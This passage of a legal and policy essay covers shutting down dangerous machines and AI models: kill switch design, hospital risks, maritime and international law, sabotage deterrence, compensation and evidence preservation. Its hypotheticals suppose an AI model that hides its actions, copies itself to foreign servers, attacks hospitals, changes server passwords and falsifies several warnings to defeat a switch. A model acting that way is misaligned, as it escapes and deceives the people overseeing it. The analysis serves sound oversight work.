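Cyberattacks have already been linked to such deaths. In 2024 criminals disabled the computers of a company that ran blood tests for London hospitals, and one hospital trust later found that a long wait for a test result had contributed to a patient's death. After a similar attack on a Düsseldorf hospital in 2020, an ambulance had to take a critically ill woman to another city, and she died, though German prosecutors could not show that the delay had killed her.

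If an official ordered the shutdown that led to such a death, the victim's position would be more like that of someone hit by debris than that of a passenger on a hijacked aircraft. In the example, an immediate shutdown without a backup causes 3 expected deaths in the hospitals. If the hospitals have 60,000 patients, each faces an average risk of 1 in 20,000, far below a passenger's in a shoot-down, and nobody can say in advance who will die. The shutdown may also protect patients, because a model that hides its actions could be giving them the wrong doses.

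Individual cases can differ greatly from the average, however. If a surgeon is using the model to guide an operation, stopping it could put the patient at a high risk of death. Much like a passenger, the patient is trapped, blameless and known to the hospital, and the German reasoning would probably protect them too. In practice, the hospital could usually finish the operation under close supervision or by hand, and the official could delay the cut-off to that one theatre by an hour. An order that leaves no time to ask about such patients is hard to defend unless the danger is extreme.

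The philosopher Jeff McMahan argued in 1993 that someone who stops giving their own aid may merely let a person die, but someone who removes aid that another person has provided may be killing. An official who stops a company's model removes help that the company was giving to the hospital, so it is little excuse that a shutdown only withdraws help while a missile kills. That excuse is stronger if the state runs the model itself, although a state also has a duty to protect its patients.

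Patients differ from both groups because others can prepare for the loss of the service they depend on. A hospital can have a second model, paper charts and staff who know how to use them, whereas nobody can give an airliner's passengers a second aircraft in flight. If patients die because the authorities never arranged any of this, a court could fault the planning, as in the Gibraltar case, even if it accepts the order to shut down the data centre.

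### The switch as a target

Some lawyers and technologists, writing in the Washington Examiner, predict that a built-in switch would itself cause disasters. They imagine an AI that has disabled air traffic control, is attacking the grid and has changed the passwords on its own servers. They argue that a switch would not solve this problem and would create new risks to critical infrastructure. They would rather require rigorous testing, secure design and resilience.

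Their scenario is a good argument against a switch that depends on the same passwords as the model. Feldgoise and colleagues cite the emergency shutdown systems in refineries and chemical plants as a precedent. Such a system normally has its own sensors, computer and valves, so a failure in the ordinary controls does not disable it. If it loses power, the valves move to a safe position. Engineers test it regularly, and for some of the most serious hazards, international standards require a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 emergencies.

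Engineers also guard against false alarms by using three sensors and stopping the plant only if at least two agree. Suppose each sensor wrongly reports danger 1% of the time and misses a real danger 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, both kinds of mistake become rarer: at least two sensors will agree on a false alarm in about 0.03% of cases (3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³) and miss a real danger in about 0.7%. An AI company could likewise require two of three warnings before a shutdown, with one each from the model's logs, the data centre and a customer.

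The precedent also supports part of the critics' case, that attackers would target the emergency system. In 2017 attackers planted malicious software in the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant. A fault put the controllers into their safe state, which shut the plant down, and nobody was hurt. The default to a safe state limited the damage, and because each plant has its own system, the attackers could not stop every plant in the country.

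An AI switch would be harder to build well than one triggered by pressure in a tank, because a model may be able to falsify several warnings at once, and then they are no longer independent. Switching a system off can also be unsafe. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically after the earthquake, as intended, but the fuel still needed cooling. The tsunami then knocked out the backup power, and three reactors melted down. Hospitals that depend on a model are in a similar position, because their patients would still need care after it was shut down.

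The objection is strongest against a single switch for many systems. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that work only with a valid authorisation. Anyone who took control of the body issuing authorisations could stop a great many computers at once. Castro (2024), in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*, adds that such chips would cost their makers money and make customers fear that the US government could turn off their computers on its own. A separate switch at each company, which staff use only after authenticating the order, is slower, but an attacker who gained control of one could stop far fewer computers.

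Whether even that is worthwhile depends on how many people a wrongful shutdown would kill. Suppose that each year a switch has a 1% chance of stopping the hospital model by mistake or through an attack, and a 0.03% chance of preventing a disaster that would kill 100 people. If a wrongful shutdown without a backup kills four people, the switch causes 0.01 × 4 = 0.04 expected deaths a year and prevents 0.03, so the critics are right. With a backup that starts within an hour, the switch causes 0.0085 expected deaths a year and prevents more than three times as many.

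## Acting against a system in another country or at sea

A court in Virginia can order a local data centre to switch off its servers, but it cannot order one in another country to do so. If the American president sends technicians or missiles there without permission, the United States is acting where only that country may enforce the law. No state has territory on the high seas, but each ship is under the authority of the state whose flag it flies. Britain destroyed a foreign ship off its coast in 1967, and the treaty that followed probably contains the most detailed rules on when a state may destroy a dangerous object outside its borders.

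### The *Torrey Canyon*

On 18 March 1967 the oil tanker *Torrey Canyon*, carrying about 120,000 tons of crude oil to Wales, ran onto rocks between Land's End and the Scilly Isles. The ship had a Liberian flag, a Bermudian owner and an Italian crew, and it lay outside British waters, which then extended only three miles from the coast. Rares (2017) recounts in *Ships that Changed the Law* that the master ordered a hard turn at the last moment but the ship did not respond, no doubt because he had left it on autopilot.

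About 30,000 tons of oil spilled almost at once. The owners hired Dutch salvage experts, who insisted they could save the ship, and a British minister said there was "no question" of destroying it. On 27 March the ship broke in two, and by then almost all the oil had leaked. The next day British forces dropped 28 tonnes of bombs, along with petrol and napalm, to burn what was left. About a quarter of the bombs missed, and the spring tide put out the flames. Oil eventually fouled 120 miles of the Cornish coast and 50 miles of Normandy.

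Britain offered no legal justification for the bombing, but it stressed the extreme danger and said it had acted only after everything else had failed. No state protested. Lawyers can therefore cite the case to show that such an act can be acceptable, but it is a poor example of how to carry one out. Griggs's *Extending the Frontiers of Liability* says the government ordered the bombing in a "mistaken belief" about what it would achieve.

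The main problem was timing. The clean-up reportedly cost the two governments over $16 million, or roughly $130 for each ton of oil. On the first day the tanks still held about 90,000 tons, which at that rate would have cost about $12 million to clean up. If 5,000 tons were left ten days later, burning all of it would have saved only about $700,000. But bombing on the first day would have destroyed a ship that experts thought they could refloat. The government was probably right to let them try, but it should have decided at the start when to end the attempt.

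The owners also used the bombing as a defence when a man who leased an English island claimed damages. Their lawyers replied that the British bombs had released most of the oil. Rares' account of the leak contradicts this, but a state that plans to destroy a leaking ship should still first record how much oil is in its tanks.

### The 1969 Intervention Convention

States adopted a treaty on such cases in November 1969. It came into force on 6 May 1975, according to *International Convention Relating to Intervention on the High Seas*, a summary by the IMO, the UN's shipping agency. The full text is in the Dutch government's treaty series, Tractatenblad, as *International Convention relating to intervention on the high seas* (1970).

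Article I lets a coastal state take necessary measures on the high seas against "grave and imminent danger" from oil pollution to its coast or "related interests", such as fishing, tourism and the health of people on the coast. The danger must follow a maritime casualty, such as a collision or stranding, and the state must reasonably expect major harm. A 1973 protocol extended this power to pollution by other harmful substances.

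Before acting, the state must consult the other states affected, especially the flag state. It must also notify the owners, and anyone else whose interests it knows are at stake, of its plans and take their views into account. It may consult independent experts from a list the UN agency keeps. In extreme urgency it can skip these steps, but it must always do its best to avoid risking lives, and must report afterwards what it did.

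Article V requires the measures to be proportionate to the actual or threatened damage, and to stop once they have achieved their aim. The state must consider:

- how much damage is likely, and how probable it is, if nobody acts
- how likely the measures are to work
- how much damage the measures themselves may cause

Britain's bombing would have been hard to defend on the first two points, because there was little oil left to burn and the sea could put out the fire.

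Under Article VI, a state that breaks these rules must pay for the damage caused by going further than was reasonably necessary. If it sinks a drifting ship worth $20 million that a tug could have towed away unharmed, it owes the owner $20 million. If sinking the ship was the only reasonable way to protect the coast, it owes nothing under this article. If the states involved cannot agree, any of them can take the dispute to conciliation and then to binding arbitration, even if the owner has not yet tried the courts of the state that acted.

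### An uncrewed ship that stops responding

The 1969 Convention would cover an uncrewed ship, because its definition of a ship, "any sea-going vessel of any type whatsoever", does not require a crew. It also does not list the permitted measures, so a coastal state could take over the ship's controls as well as tow or sink it. Consultation would be more useful than it was in 1967, because the owner may be able to say what the software will do next or regain control remotely. With nobody on board, the duty to avoid risking lives would mainly protect salvage crews and people on other ships.

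It is less clear when a software fault becomes a "maritime casualty". The definition includes any occurrence on board that causes material damage to a ship or its cargo, or an imminent threat of it. An uncrewed tanker heading for a reef meets that condition. One that does not follow its owner's commands but holds a safe course in open water may not, even though tugs could most easily deal with it then.

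The Convention's larger gap is that it covers only pollution. A battery-powered ship carrying steel could hit a ferry terminal and kill hundreds of people without spilling anything the Convention covers. The coastal state has much wider powers once the ship enters its territorial sea, now usually 12 nautical miles wide, but a ship travelling at 15 knots crosses that distance in 48 minutes. To act earlier, the state would need the flag state's consent or a justification from general international law. It would also need one of these to act against a foreign navy's uncrewed ship, because the Convention excludes warships and other state vessels on non-commercial service.

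Consent is the simplest answer. A flag state could give it in advance. For example, when it registers an uncrewed ship, it could agree that any coastal state may disable the ship if the owner has lost control.

### Necessity between states

Without consent or a treaty, a state may plead necessity, an excuse for breaking an obligation to another state. This is different from the necessity step of the proportionality test. The conditions for the plea are in Article 25 of the articles on state responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but the International Court of Justice had already accepted the main conditions as customary law in 1997, in a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube.

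The act must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and it must not seriously harm an essential interest of the other state or of the international community. A state cannot use the excuse if it contributed substantially to the situation, or if the obligation it broke rules the excuse out.

These conditions are strict. An act is not the "only way" if another lawful method exists, even a costlier or less convenient one. The state must show that the peril is real, not just possible, and it is not the sole judge of whether the peril is real. It can meet this test even if experts disagree about some of the science, and a peril far in the future can count as imminent if it is already certain. Hungary's argument failed in 1997 partly because it could have dealt with the environmental dangers in other ways and had helped to create the situation.

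The drafters left the question of whether a state may use force to the rules on force, rather than to necessity. Under Article 26, no excuse in the articles covers a breach of a peremptory norm (a rule so basic that states cannot set it aside), such as the ban on aggression. Some lawyers argue that a small, careful use of force is not aggression and that necessity might therefore excuse it. The *Torrey Canyon* supports this argument only to a limited extent, because bombing a wreck in international waters is very different from bombing a building in Liberia.

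### Self-defence against a malfunction

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans the use of force between states. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". If a foreign military drone loses contact with its operators and starts firing across a border, has an armed attack occurred even though nobody ordered it?

Lawyers disagree about whether accidental force breaches the ban on the use of force. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, notes that most writers require intent, but they define it differently. On the narrowest view, the state must hit the target it meant to hit. Broader views require only that the state meant to use force against that country, or against anyone at all. Even on the broadest, a missile that launches because of a technical fault does not breach the ban.

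Buchan argues that a state can breach Article 2(4) without intending to. In 1999 an American aircraft using outdated maps bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Writers who require intent point out that China did not expressly accuse the United States of breaching Article 2(4), but China did say that the attack broke international law "whether deliberate or not". This is weaker evidence than it sounds, since a state that has just lost an embassy will condemn the attack in general terms without working out which article it broke. When the USS *Vincennes* destroyed an Iranian airliner, Iran also argued that even a genuine mistake would have been just as unlawful. Australia and New Zealand have said that the "intended or reasonably expected" effects of a cyber operation count, which can include effects the state did not intend.

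Even if Buchan is right, a malfunction that breaches the ban does not automatically permit a military response. The International Court of Justice reserves the term "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force. In its 2003 ruling on American strikes on Iranian oil platforms, it also noted the lack of proof that anyone had laid a mine with the specific intention of harming American ships. This suggests intent matters for self-defence, though some scholars read the case more narrowly.

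Both positions are sensible. A software bug could start a lawful war if intent is never required, but always requiring it may force a country to watch a machine kill its people while the owner searches for the fault. A reasonable compromise would take account of what the owner state knows. Buchan mentions that a state can count as intending harm that is virtually certain to follow from its acts. Once a government knows that its drone is killing people across the border and chooses not to stop it, it can hardly call the deaths unintended. Before then, the victim state may still shoot down the drone over its own territory, which does not require attacking the other state.

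### A runaway model in a foreign data centre

Suppose an AI model has copied itself from its developer's computers in country A to rented servers in country B and is now disabling hospital networks in A. A private firm in B owns the servers and did not know what its customer was running.

If B cooperates, A does not need to invoke necessity or self-defence. Officials in A send their evidence, and officials in B disconnect the servers under their own law. B may also let A's technicians do it remotely. A must stay within what B agreed to, so permission to disconnect one customer does not cover deleting all the data in the building. B's officials still need a power under domestic law to give the order, and many countries have no such power for AI models. A treaty could at least give each government a contact who is available at any hour and has authority to act.

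B may be willing but unable to help, perhaps because it has no specialists or the model has disabled its police computers. A should then offer to send people. If B refuses, it needs a good explanation, but its lack of expertise does not give A a right to enter without B's permission.

The hardest case is when B's government denies the danger or welcomes the harm to A. A can still act at home by ordering its own network companies to block traffic from the data centre and by moving hospitals onto backups. If B knowingly lets its territory be used to harm another state, it is probably breaking international law, and A may respond with countermeasures. These are acts short of force that would otherwise be unlawful, taken to press a state to meet its obligations. A limited cyber operation that stops only the rogue model might qualify.

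Necessity could support the same operation even if B had done nothing wrong. Patients' lives are clearly an essential interest, and disconnecting one customer would hardly damage an essential interest of B. A may have trouble meeting the condition about contribution if its government had been running the model or had ignored warnings that it might escape, because B could reply that A helped to create the emergency. A private developer's carelessness would not automatically count against A.

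A missile strike is much harder to justify. No state directs the program, so A would have to argue both that a malfunction can be an armed attack and that A may use force in B even though B is not responsible. The United States has argued since 2014 that it may strike armed groups in a country that is "unwilling or unable" to stop them, and has used this to justify attacks on the Islamic State group in Syria. Many governments have never accepted this argument, and those groups, unlike a malfunctioning program, intended their attacks.

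A strike would probably also start an armed conflict between A and B, in which the rules on lawful targets would apply. *Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), explains that a data centre serving both civilians and the military can be a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. A rogue model that attacks hospitals for no state's benefit may contribute nothing to B's military action. The building might then be a civilian object, which A may not attack however dangerous the program inside it is. After Iran attacked data centres in 2026, Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) judged that the attacks were likely war crimes. It said there was too little information to reach a judgment on American and Israeli strikes on Tehran, but that they risked being indiscriminate.

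The strike may not work. If copies are running at three known sites and each missile has an 80% chance of destroying its target, the chance of destroying all three is 0.8³, or about 51%. If there is a hidden fourth copy, the strike can't destroy them all. B's police could search the buildings, trace payments and question the firm's staff, so persuading B is worth a great deal of effort even when people die with every hour of delay. Global alternatives, such as shutting down the internet, are even worse than a strike.

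The UN Security Council could authorise force against B, which would remove most of the legal doubts. But any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution, and two of them, the United States and China, have most of the world's largest AI data centres.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Some writers want states to act before a dangerous system exists. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts that great powers will not let a rival build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Such a system would endanger everyone if the rival lost control of it, and could let the rival dominate everyone else if it kept control. Other states would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded. Because each government expects this, none should dare to race ahead. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction,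 after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and says that it already exists by default.

To keep deterrence stable, Hendrycks and colleagues say states should tell one another which actions would provoke which responses, build large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks a site that only runs consumer services. AI systems might one day do the inspecting and report only whether a site is following the rules, without revealing its secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that physical strikes will probably be unnecessary, and they want better cyberattacks partly to avoid them.

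The proposal has serious legal difficulties, because a rival's research project is not an armed attack. Buchan points out that the Charter also bans threats of force if carrying them out would be unlawful, so publicly threatening to bomb a data centre could itself be a breach. Milder methods are easier to defend. The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* concludes that some cyber sabotage of China's AI development, such as corrupting training data, could avoid breaching the ban on force. Such sabotage may still be unlawful as a violation of China's sovereignty.

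| Step on the ladder | Example | Likely position under international law |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading a developer's messages | No general ban, though usually a crime under local law |
| Covert sabotage | Spoiling a training run | Perhaps below force, but may violate sovereignty |
| Open cyberattack | Disabling the cooling or deleting code | Force if the damage is serious; states differ on purely digital damage |
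| Physical strike | A missile at a data centre or its power plant | Force, so it needs self-defence or the Security Council |
| Wider hostilities | Striking many sites, or threatening other assets | The same, with a much higher risk of war |

A plea of necessity is unlikely to supply the missing legal justification. A state would have to prove a peril that experts dispute, and a state racing to build the same technology has arguably contributed to that peril.

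Strategists have other doubts. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, rejects the plan's central prediction, and IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the argument into three claims and examines the grounds for doubting each. A simple calculation shows how much the threat has to achieve. Let *s* be the chance that rivals detect a project and disable it in time, *G* the gain from succeeding and *L* the loss from sabotage. A government that only compares these is deterred if

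s × L > (1 − s) × G

If rivals have an 80% chance of noticing the project and then an 80% chance of stopping it, *s* is 0.64, so the threat works only if the gain is less than about 1.8 times the loss. The loss here may be one data centre and a few months' work, whereas in a nuclear war it is the country itself, which no gain could outweigh. The possible gain, according to the proposal, is dominance over every rival. Threatening other assets raises the loss, *L*, but also makes a war more likely.

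Secrecy can also weaken deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, which gives saboteurs cover. But a government that thinks a bug caused the failure has not been deterred, and one that wrongly blames a rival for a real bug may retaliate. Sabotage could also make a model harder to control if it corrupts the model's training and the developer does not notice.

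Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply to critics that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that the right measures could turn this impulse into stable deterrence. This is a good argument for inspections and clear communication between rivals, which would help even if the rest of the plan failed, but a weaker one for threatening physical strikes, because those threats add a risk of war to the risk the sabotage was meant to remove.

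### Enforcing a treaty by air strike

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky goes further. In 2023 he argued that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would most likely kill everyone, whoever built it, and that states should therefore agree to stop large training runs everywhere, with no exceptions for governments or armies. *Refining MAIM*, a paper from MIRI, the research institute he co-founded, quotes him as saying that the signatories should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside the agreement broke its limits. He was describing action by governments under a common rule, not attacks by private people.

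Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium, but they agree with Yudkowsky that states will break moratorium treaties unless somebody threatens force. The deterrence by sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe leaves each power to judge its rivals. Yudkowsky's threat is fairer and easier to predict because it enforces a public limit that also binds the states making the threat.

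The treaty would still not make the air strike lawful, because it binds only the states that join it, and their duties under the UN Charter override any other agreement (Article 103). The signatories could accept inspections of their own data centres, and perhaps agree in advance to let others disable a site that broke the limit. They could not give themselves a right to bomb a country that never signed. They would need a Security Council resolution to do that, or a much wider idea of self-defence than most states accept.

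The plan also depends on finding the data centre in time. According to MIRI, it assumes that states can monitor some level of AI progress, and that stopping projects at that level would prevent smarter-than-human systems. The assumption becomes less plausible as developers learn to train powerful models with fewer chips at smaller sites.

If the violator has nuclear weapons, the strike could start a nuclear war. Yudkowsky accepts some risk of this, and on his assumptions the strike would save lives in expectation. Suppose a strike has a 1% chance of causing a war that kills a billion people, which is 10 million expected deaths. If the system might kill all eight billion people, the strike prevents more expected deaths than it causes if it cuts the chance of extinction by more than 0.125 percentage points. Somebody who thinks the system will almost certainly kill everyone would therefore accept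 nearly any war to stop it.

The disagreement is mostly about how likely extinction is and whether one strike would prevent it or only delay it. No government can measure either reliably. A government that greatly overestimated the danger would be just as sincere in deciding to strike, and its missiles would kill people immediately to prevent a disaster that might never have come. This is a strong reason not to let the state that wants to strike be the only judge of the danger. But an outside body with the power to block strikes might block one that was needed, and Yudkowsky could fairly reply that nobody would be left to correct that mistake.

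## Compensation, investigation and preserving what was stopped

Even when an official stops a dangerous machine in time, someone usually suffers a loss. An operator may lose a drone, a farmer may be left with a hole in the roof, or a company may go two weeks without software it relies on. English and American law on who pays for such losses developed from cases about property destroyed to stop city fires or by retreating armies, and it tends to leave owners uncompensated.

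### Public necessity

On 24 December 1849, San Francisco's chief magistrate, John Geary, blew up Pascal Surocco's house and store to stop a large fire. The owners were still carrying out their goods. They sued Geary for $65,000, and the trial court awarded them $7,500. The Supreme Court of California overturned the award in *Surocco v. Geary* (1853).

Under the rule of public necessity, somebody who destroys property in good faith to avert a public disaster does not have to pay for it if the necessity is clear. If there was neither actual nor apparent necessity, the owner can sue for trespass. In *Correas v. City of San Francisco* (1851), Bennett rejected a claim against the city itself over a building that was brought down on the mayor's orders during a fire.

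The house would have burned within minutes anyway, so its owners lost very little when Geary blew it up. That reason does not cover the goods, which the owners could have saved. The judges feared that if officials had to pay for such goods, they would too often wait for the owners to remove them, and the fire would spread. This is a good reason not to make Geary pay personally, but a much weaker reason for the city not to pay, and the judges themselves hoped that the legislature would provide for compensation.

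A century later, American judges applied the same idea to war. On 31 December 1941, as Japanese troops entered Manila, the US Army demolished three companies' oil terminals there. The government later paid for the oil and vehicles that the Army had used or destroyed, but not for the terminals. In *United States v. Caltex Philippines* (1952), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the government owed nothing more. The majority compared the demolition to destroying a few buildings to save a town from fire. The vote was 7–2, according to Ballotpedia's *United States v. Caltex (Philippines), Inc. et al*. Justice William Douglas objected that the terminals were not a public nuisance. The Army had destroyed them to help win the war, so in his view the public should pay, as it would for requisitioned food. A runaway drone is a nuisance in this sense, so its owner would probably have lost even under Douglas's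 view.

The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, reached the opposite result in *Burmah Oil Company (Burma Trading) Limited v Lord Advocate* in April 1964. British forces had destroyed the company's installations near Rangoon the day before the Japanese took the city. The court held that the Crown had to pay for property it lawfully destroyed under its prerogative (powers the government holds without a statute), except for damage in battle.

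Parliament then abolished the right to such payments, for the past as well as the future, in the *War Damage Act 1965*. Hansard's *War Damage Bill* records the argument for it by Viscount Dilhorne, a Conservative. Britain had already shared out £10 million among European businesses in Burma, of which Burmah Oil received about £4.75 million. He thought it unfair to pay one kind of loss in full when everybody else had received only part of theirs. That argument makes sense after a war that ruined millions of people, but not after the destruction of one drone. The Act covers only war, so the Burmah Oil principle may survive in peacetime. It would rarely help owners, however, because British officials now act mostly under statutes, which determine what an owner can claim.

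### The house in McKinney

In July 2020 an armed fugitive took a 15-year-old girl into Vicki Baker's house in McKinney, Texas. The girl got out, but he refused to surrender, and police used explosives, armoured vehicles and toxic gas before a drone showed that he had killed himself. They wrecked the house and left Baker's dog blind and deaf. The city refused to pay. Her insurer also refused, citing a common exclusion for damage caused by the government, according to her lawyers' *Application for Extension* (2024). A jury awarded her $59,656.59, about 30 cents per McKinney resident.

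In *Baker v. City of McKinney* (Higginson, 2023), a federal appeals court reversed that award. The city had argued that the Fifth Amendment, which requires compensation when the government takes private property, never applies to police work. The court rejected this but found a narrower exception, under which the government owes nothing if damaging the property was objectively necessary in an active emergency to prevent imminent harm to people. The exception applied because Baker had praised the police throughout and agreed that the damage was necessary.

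This rule gives owners a reason to accuse the police of overreacting even when they think the police did well. Elrod and Oldham (2024) dissented when the full court declined to rehear *Baker v. City of McKinney*. They raised the question of fairness, quoting an older principle that the government should not make a few people bear burdens that belong to the public as a whole. The Supreme Court also declined to hear the case, though two justices had reservations, according to *Uno Reverse! CA5 Approves State Takings Remedy After Fifth Amendment Failed* (2026).

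Baker eventually won under state law. On 22 May 2026, the Fifth Circuit upheld the same sum in *Baker v. City of McKinney* under the Texas Constitution, which covers property that the government has "taken, damaged, or destroyed". It followed a 1980 Texas case about a house that police had destroyed to catch three escaped convicts. The Texas court had found no fault with the police but held that innocent third parties should receive compensation. A city can still plead "great public necessity", and the Texas court gave war, riot and pestilence as examples. An AI model disabling hospitals across the state might qualify, but one runaway drone almost certainly would not.

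The 2026 opinion is unpublished, which limits its weight as precedent, but other states may be taking a similar approach. The legal blog page *SWAT takings* reports that on 9 September 2026 Georgia's highest court also refused to treat police power as an automatic defence.

### Paying people who did not cause the danger

Under German police law, compensation depends on who is responsible for the danger. Kirchhof, in *Kostenersatz und Schadensausgleich*, lecture notes on the law of Baden-Württemberg, explains that people can be responsible through their conduct or merely because they own the dangerous thing. Those responsible must accept lawful police measures without compensation, even if they did nothing wrong. Anyone else on whom the police impose a loss can claim reasonable compensation for having made a special sacrifice. So can someone who only appeared to be the source of the danger,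 if they were not to blame for the appearance.

Bavaria's compensation rule, *Art. 87 Entschädigungsanspruch* (Gesetze Bayern), expressly covers uninvolved people whom a police measure kills or injures, and other losses that they cannot reasonably be expected to bear. They have no claim to the extent that the measure also directly protected them or their property. *Aufopferung* (Pestalozza, 2012) reprints similar rules from the Federal Police Act as it stood in 2012. The Bundestag approved a new act in July 2026 (DW, *Germany massively expands federal police powers*, 2026), so future claimants against the Federal Police will have to check whether it keeps those rules.

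### Three claimants

Suppose officers shoot down the survey company's faulty drone before it reaches the county fair, and the company wants $30,000 for it. The company would almost certainly get nothing under the US Constitution, and the Texas rule protects innocent third parties, not the owner of the thing that caused the emergency. Under German law the company would also get nothing and might have to pay some of the police's costs.

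The company has a much better claim if the shot was plainly unnecessary, for example because its pilot had regained control and told the officers so. Californian judges would have called that trespass in 1853, and German states compensate for unlawful measures. The 1969 treaty on ships requires a state to pay for going further than was reasonably necessary. Even then, a fair payment would reflect what the drone was worth when the officers fired. If it had only a 20% chance of landing intact, the shot cost the company about $6,000.

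Suppose the wreck falls through a farmer's roof and breaks his leg. The American constitutional rules protect property, so they do not cover the leg. Texas courts will usually award compensation for the roof only if officials knew the damage was substantially certain, which is rarely true of stray debris. The farmer could therefore end up worse off than Baker, whose house the police damaged on purpose. He could sue for negligence, but American governments have broad immunity from such claims.

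In Bavaria the state would pay for the farmer's treatment and lost earnings, and for his roof if he could not reasonably be expected to bear that loss himself. The drone would have passed over his farm, so shooting it down protected other people. A stallholder hit by a fragment at the fair might receive less, because the shot protected them too. If officials move a danger onto a farmer because he has few neighbours, everyone they protect should share the cost.

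The third claimant is a translation firm that loses $200,000 because the government switches off its AI model for 18 days over a warning that turns out to be false. The firm's property is undamaged. In 1923 the US Supreme Court rejected a claim from Omnia, a company that had lost a valuable steel contract when the government requisitioned the steelmaker's entire output. The translation firm would probably lose for the same reason.

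The firm might do a little better under German police law. According to Durner's *Entschädigungs- und Ersatzansprüche*, North Rhine-Westphalia pays for unlawful measures even if no official was at fault, but judges lawfulness by what officials could know at the time. A measure based on an honest mistake and good evidence is therefore lawful, and the firm would have to claim as a bystander. The 2012 federal rules allowed compensation for lost profit beyond ordinary earnings only to avoid undue hardship. A court might also doubt that the firm had made a special sacrifice if a million other customers lost the same service. The developer could have a stronger claim than its customers because it wrongly appeared to be the source of the danger.

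| If officials acted lawfully | US Constitution | Texas Constitution | German police law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator of the faulty drone | Nothing | Probably nothing | Nothing, and perhaps a bill |
| Farmer hit by debris | Probably nothing | Roof, if damage was substantially certain | Usually compensation |
| Customer of the AI model | Probably nothing | Probably nothing | Uncertain, with limits on lost profit |

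### When the manufacturer caused the fault

The farmer should not have to wait for compensation while the company, its supplier and the police argue about a software fault. The 2012 German federal rules sensibly had the state pay the bystander, who had to transfer any matching claims against others to the state. The state could then recover the money from whoever was responsible for the danger. Under police law, that is normally the drone's operator, who can in turn sue the manufacturer.

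A new European Union directive on defective products makes the last step easier. It treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The manufacturer must pay for injuries and damage to private property even if the claimant cannot prove negligence. But the directive does not cover a business's lost profits, so it would not help the translation firm.

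When the police shoot down a machine because its software is faulty, the manufacturer should pay for the results of a reasonable response, and the state should pay for the rest. Manufacturers will argue that the police caused the debris, but anyone who sells a machine that can fly off on its own should expect somebody to bring it down. Their argument is stronger when officials make things much worse. The company that built the Hellcat's controls, for example, should not have had to pay for the fires that 208 Air Force rockets started near Palmdale.

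### Careless or hesitant officials

A county that never pays for the damage it does has less reason to avoid it. Suppose a drone has a 1% chance of destroying a $10 million substation, and shooting it down would do $400,000 of damage to a house. Shooting it down would prevent only $100,000 of damage on average, but the county wouldn't have to pay for the house.

If the county has to pay for the house, it will hold fire, which is right in this case. But if the chance of hitting the substation is 10%, shooting saves $1 million on average. The power company gets that benefit while the county pays for the house, so the sheriff may hesitate when shooting would be right. Compensation from a national fund would avoid this, especially if the fund recovered money only from agencies that had acted without good reason. Officials should rarely be personally liable. Whether a court should punish or excuse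 an official who unlawfully kills people is a separate question.

The Fifth Circuit's exception also encourages officials to wait. It applies to an active emergency with imminent harm, so an official who acts early, when there is still time to choose a safe place, is more likely to have to pay than one who delays. In the Burmah Oil case, Lord Reid thought it would be strange for the law to discourage necessary preparations until it was probably too late for them to work. Paying bystanders whether the danger was minutes or days away would remove this incentive.

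Compensating the operator of a faulty drone would be a mistake because operators who were always compensated would have less reason to maintain their machines. The German rule seems the best available. Under it, bystanders receive compensation, but people responsible for the danger receive it only if the state acted unlawfully. Its main weakness is that it treats a careful owner whose machine had a hidden fault the same way as a careless owner.

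### What investigators need

Nobody can divide the costs fairly without knowing why the machine failed. The Navy recovered its Fire Scout and could examine it, whereas the Air Force's Reaper had hit a mountain. An investigator examining a drone wants its memory card, flight controller and radio, and a record of every command the police sent, because jamming may have changed what the drone did. Officers should photograph the debris before anyone moves it.

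Under the international standards for air accidents, the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame, which makes engineers more willing to admit mistakes. The farmer's lawyer needs much of the same evidence to show who was to blame, so the wreck should go to someone independent of both the operator and the police.

An AI model's logs record what it did, but investigators need its weights to run it again. They can then put it back in the same situation, change one instruction and see whether it still misbehaves. If the model hides its actions in one run out of 1,000, investigators need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). They also need the model's instructions, its stored notes and the exact software around it, since the same weights can behave very differently with other tools.

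At least one copy of the logs should be stored where the model could not edit it. As soon as investigators receive the weights, they should also record a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The AI Kill Switch Act places the duty to preserve evidence on the company. A good rule would also bind the government, since officials who ordered a mistaken shutdown may want the evidence gone as much as the company does.

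### Suspending before deleting

Deleting a model adds little to safety in the first hours. If the computers are off and the weights are on disconnected drives in a locked room, the model is not doing anything. If other copies are running elsewhere, deleting this one only deprives investigators of the best way to learn how the others behave.

The main argument for deletion is that somebody might steal the weights or switch the model back on. As a rough comparison with invented numbers, suppose that replacing the model would cost $300 million and there is a 30% chance that the alarm was false. Deleting it immediately then wastes $90 million on average, before counting the lost evidence. If thieves have a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of taking the stored copy and doing $100 billion of damage with it, keeping it costs $10 million a year on average, and a year's investigation is easily worth that.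 If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the average cost rises to $100 million a year, and the argument for deleting the copy after a few months becomes strong.

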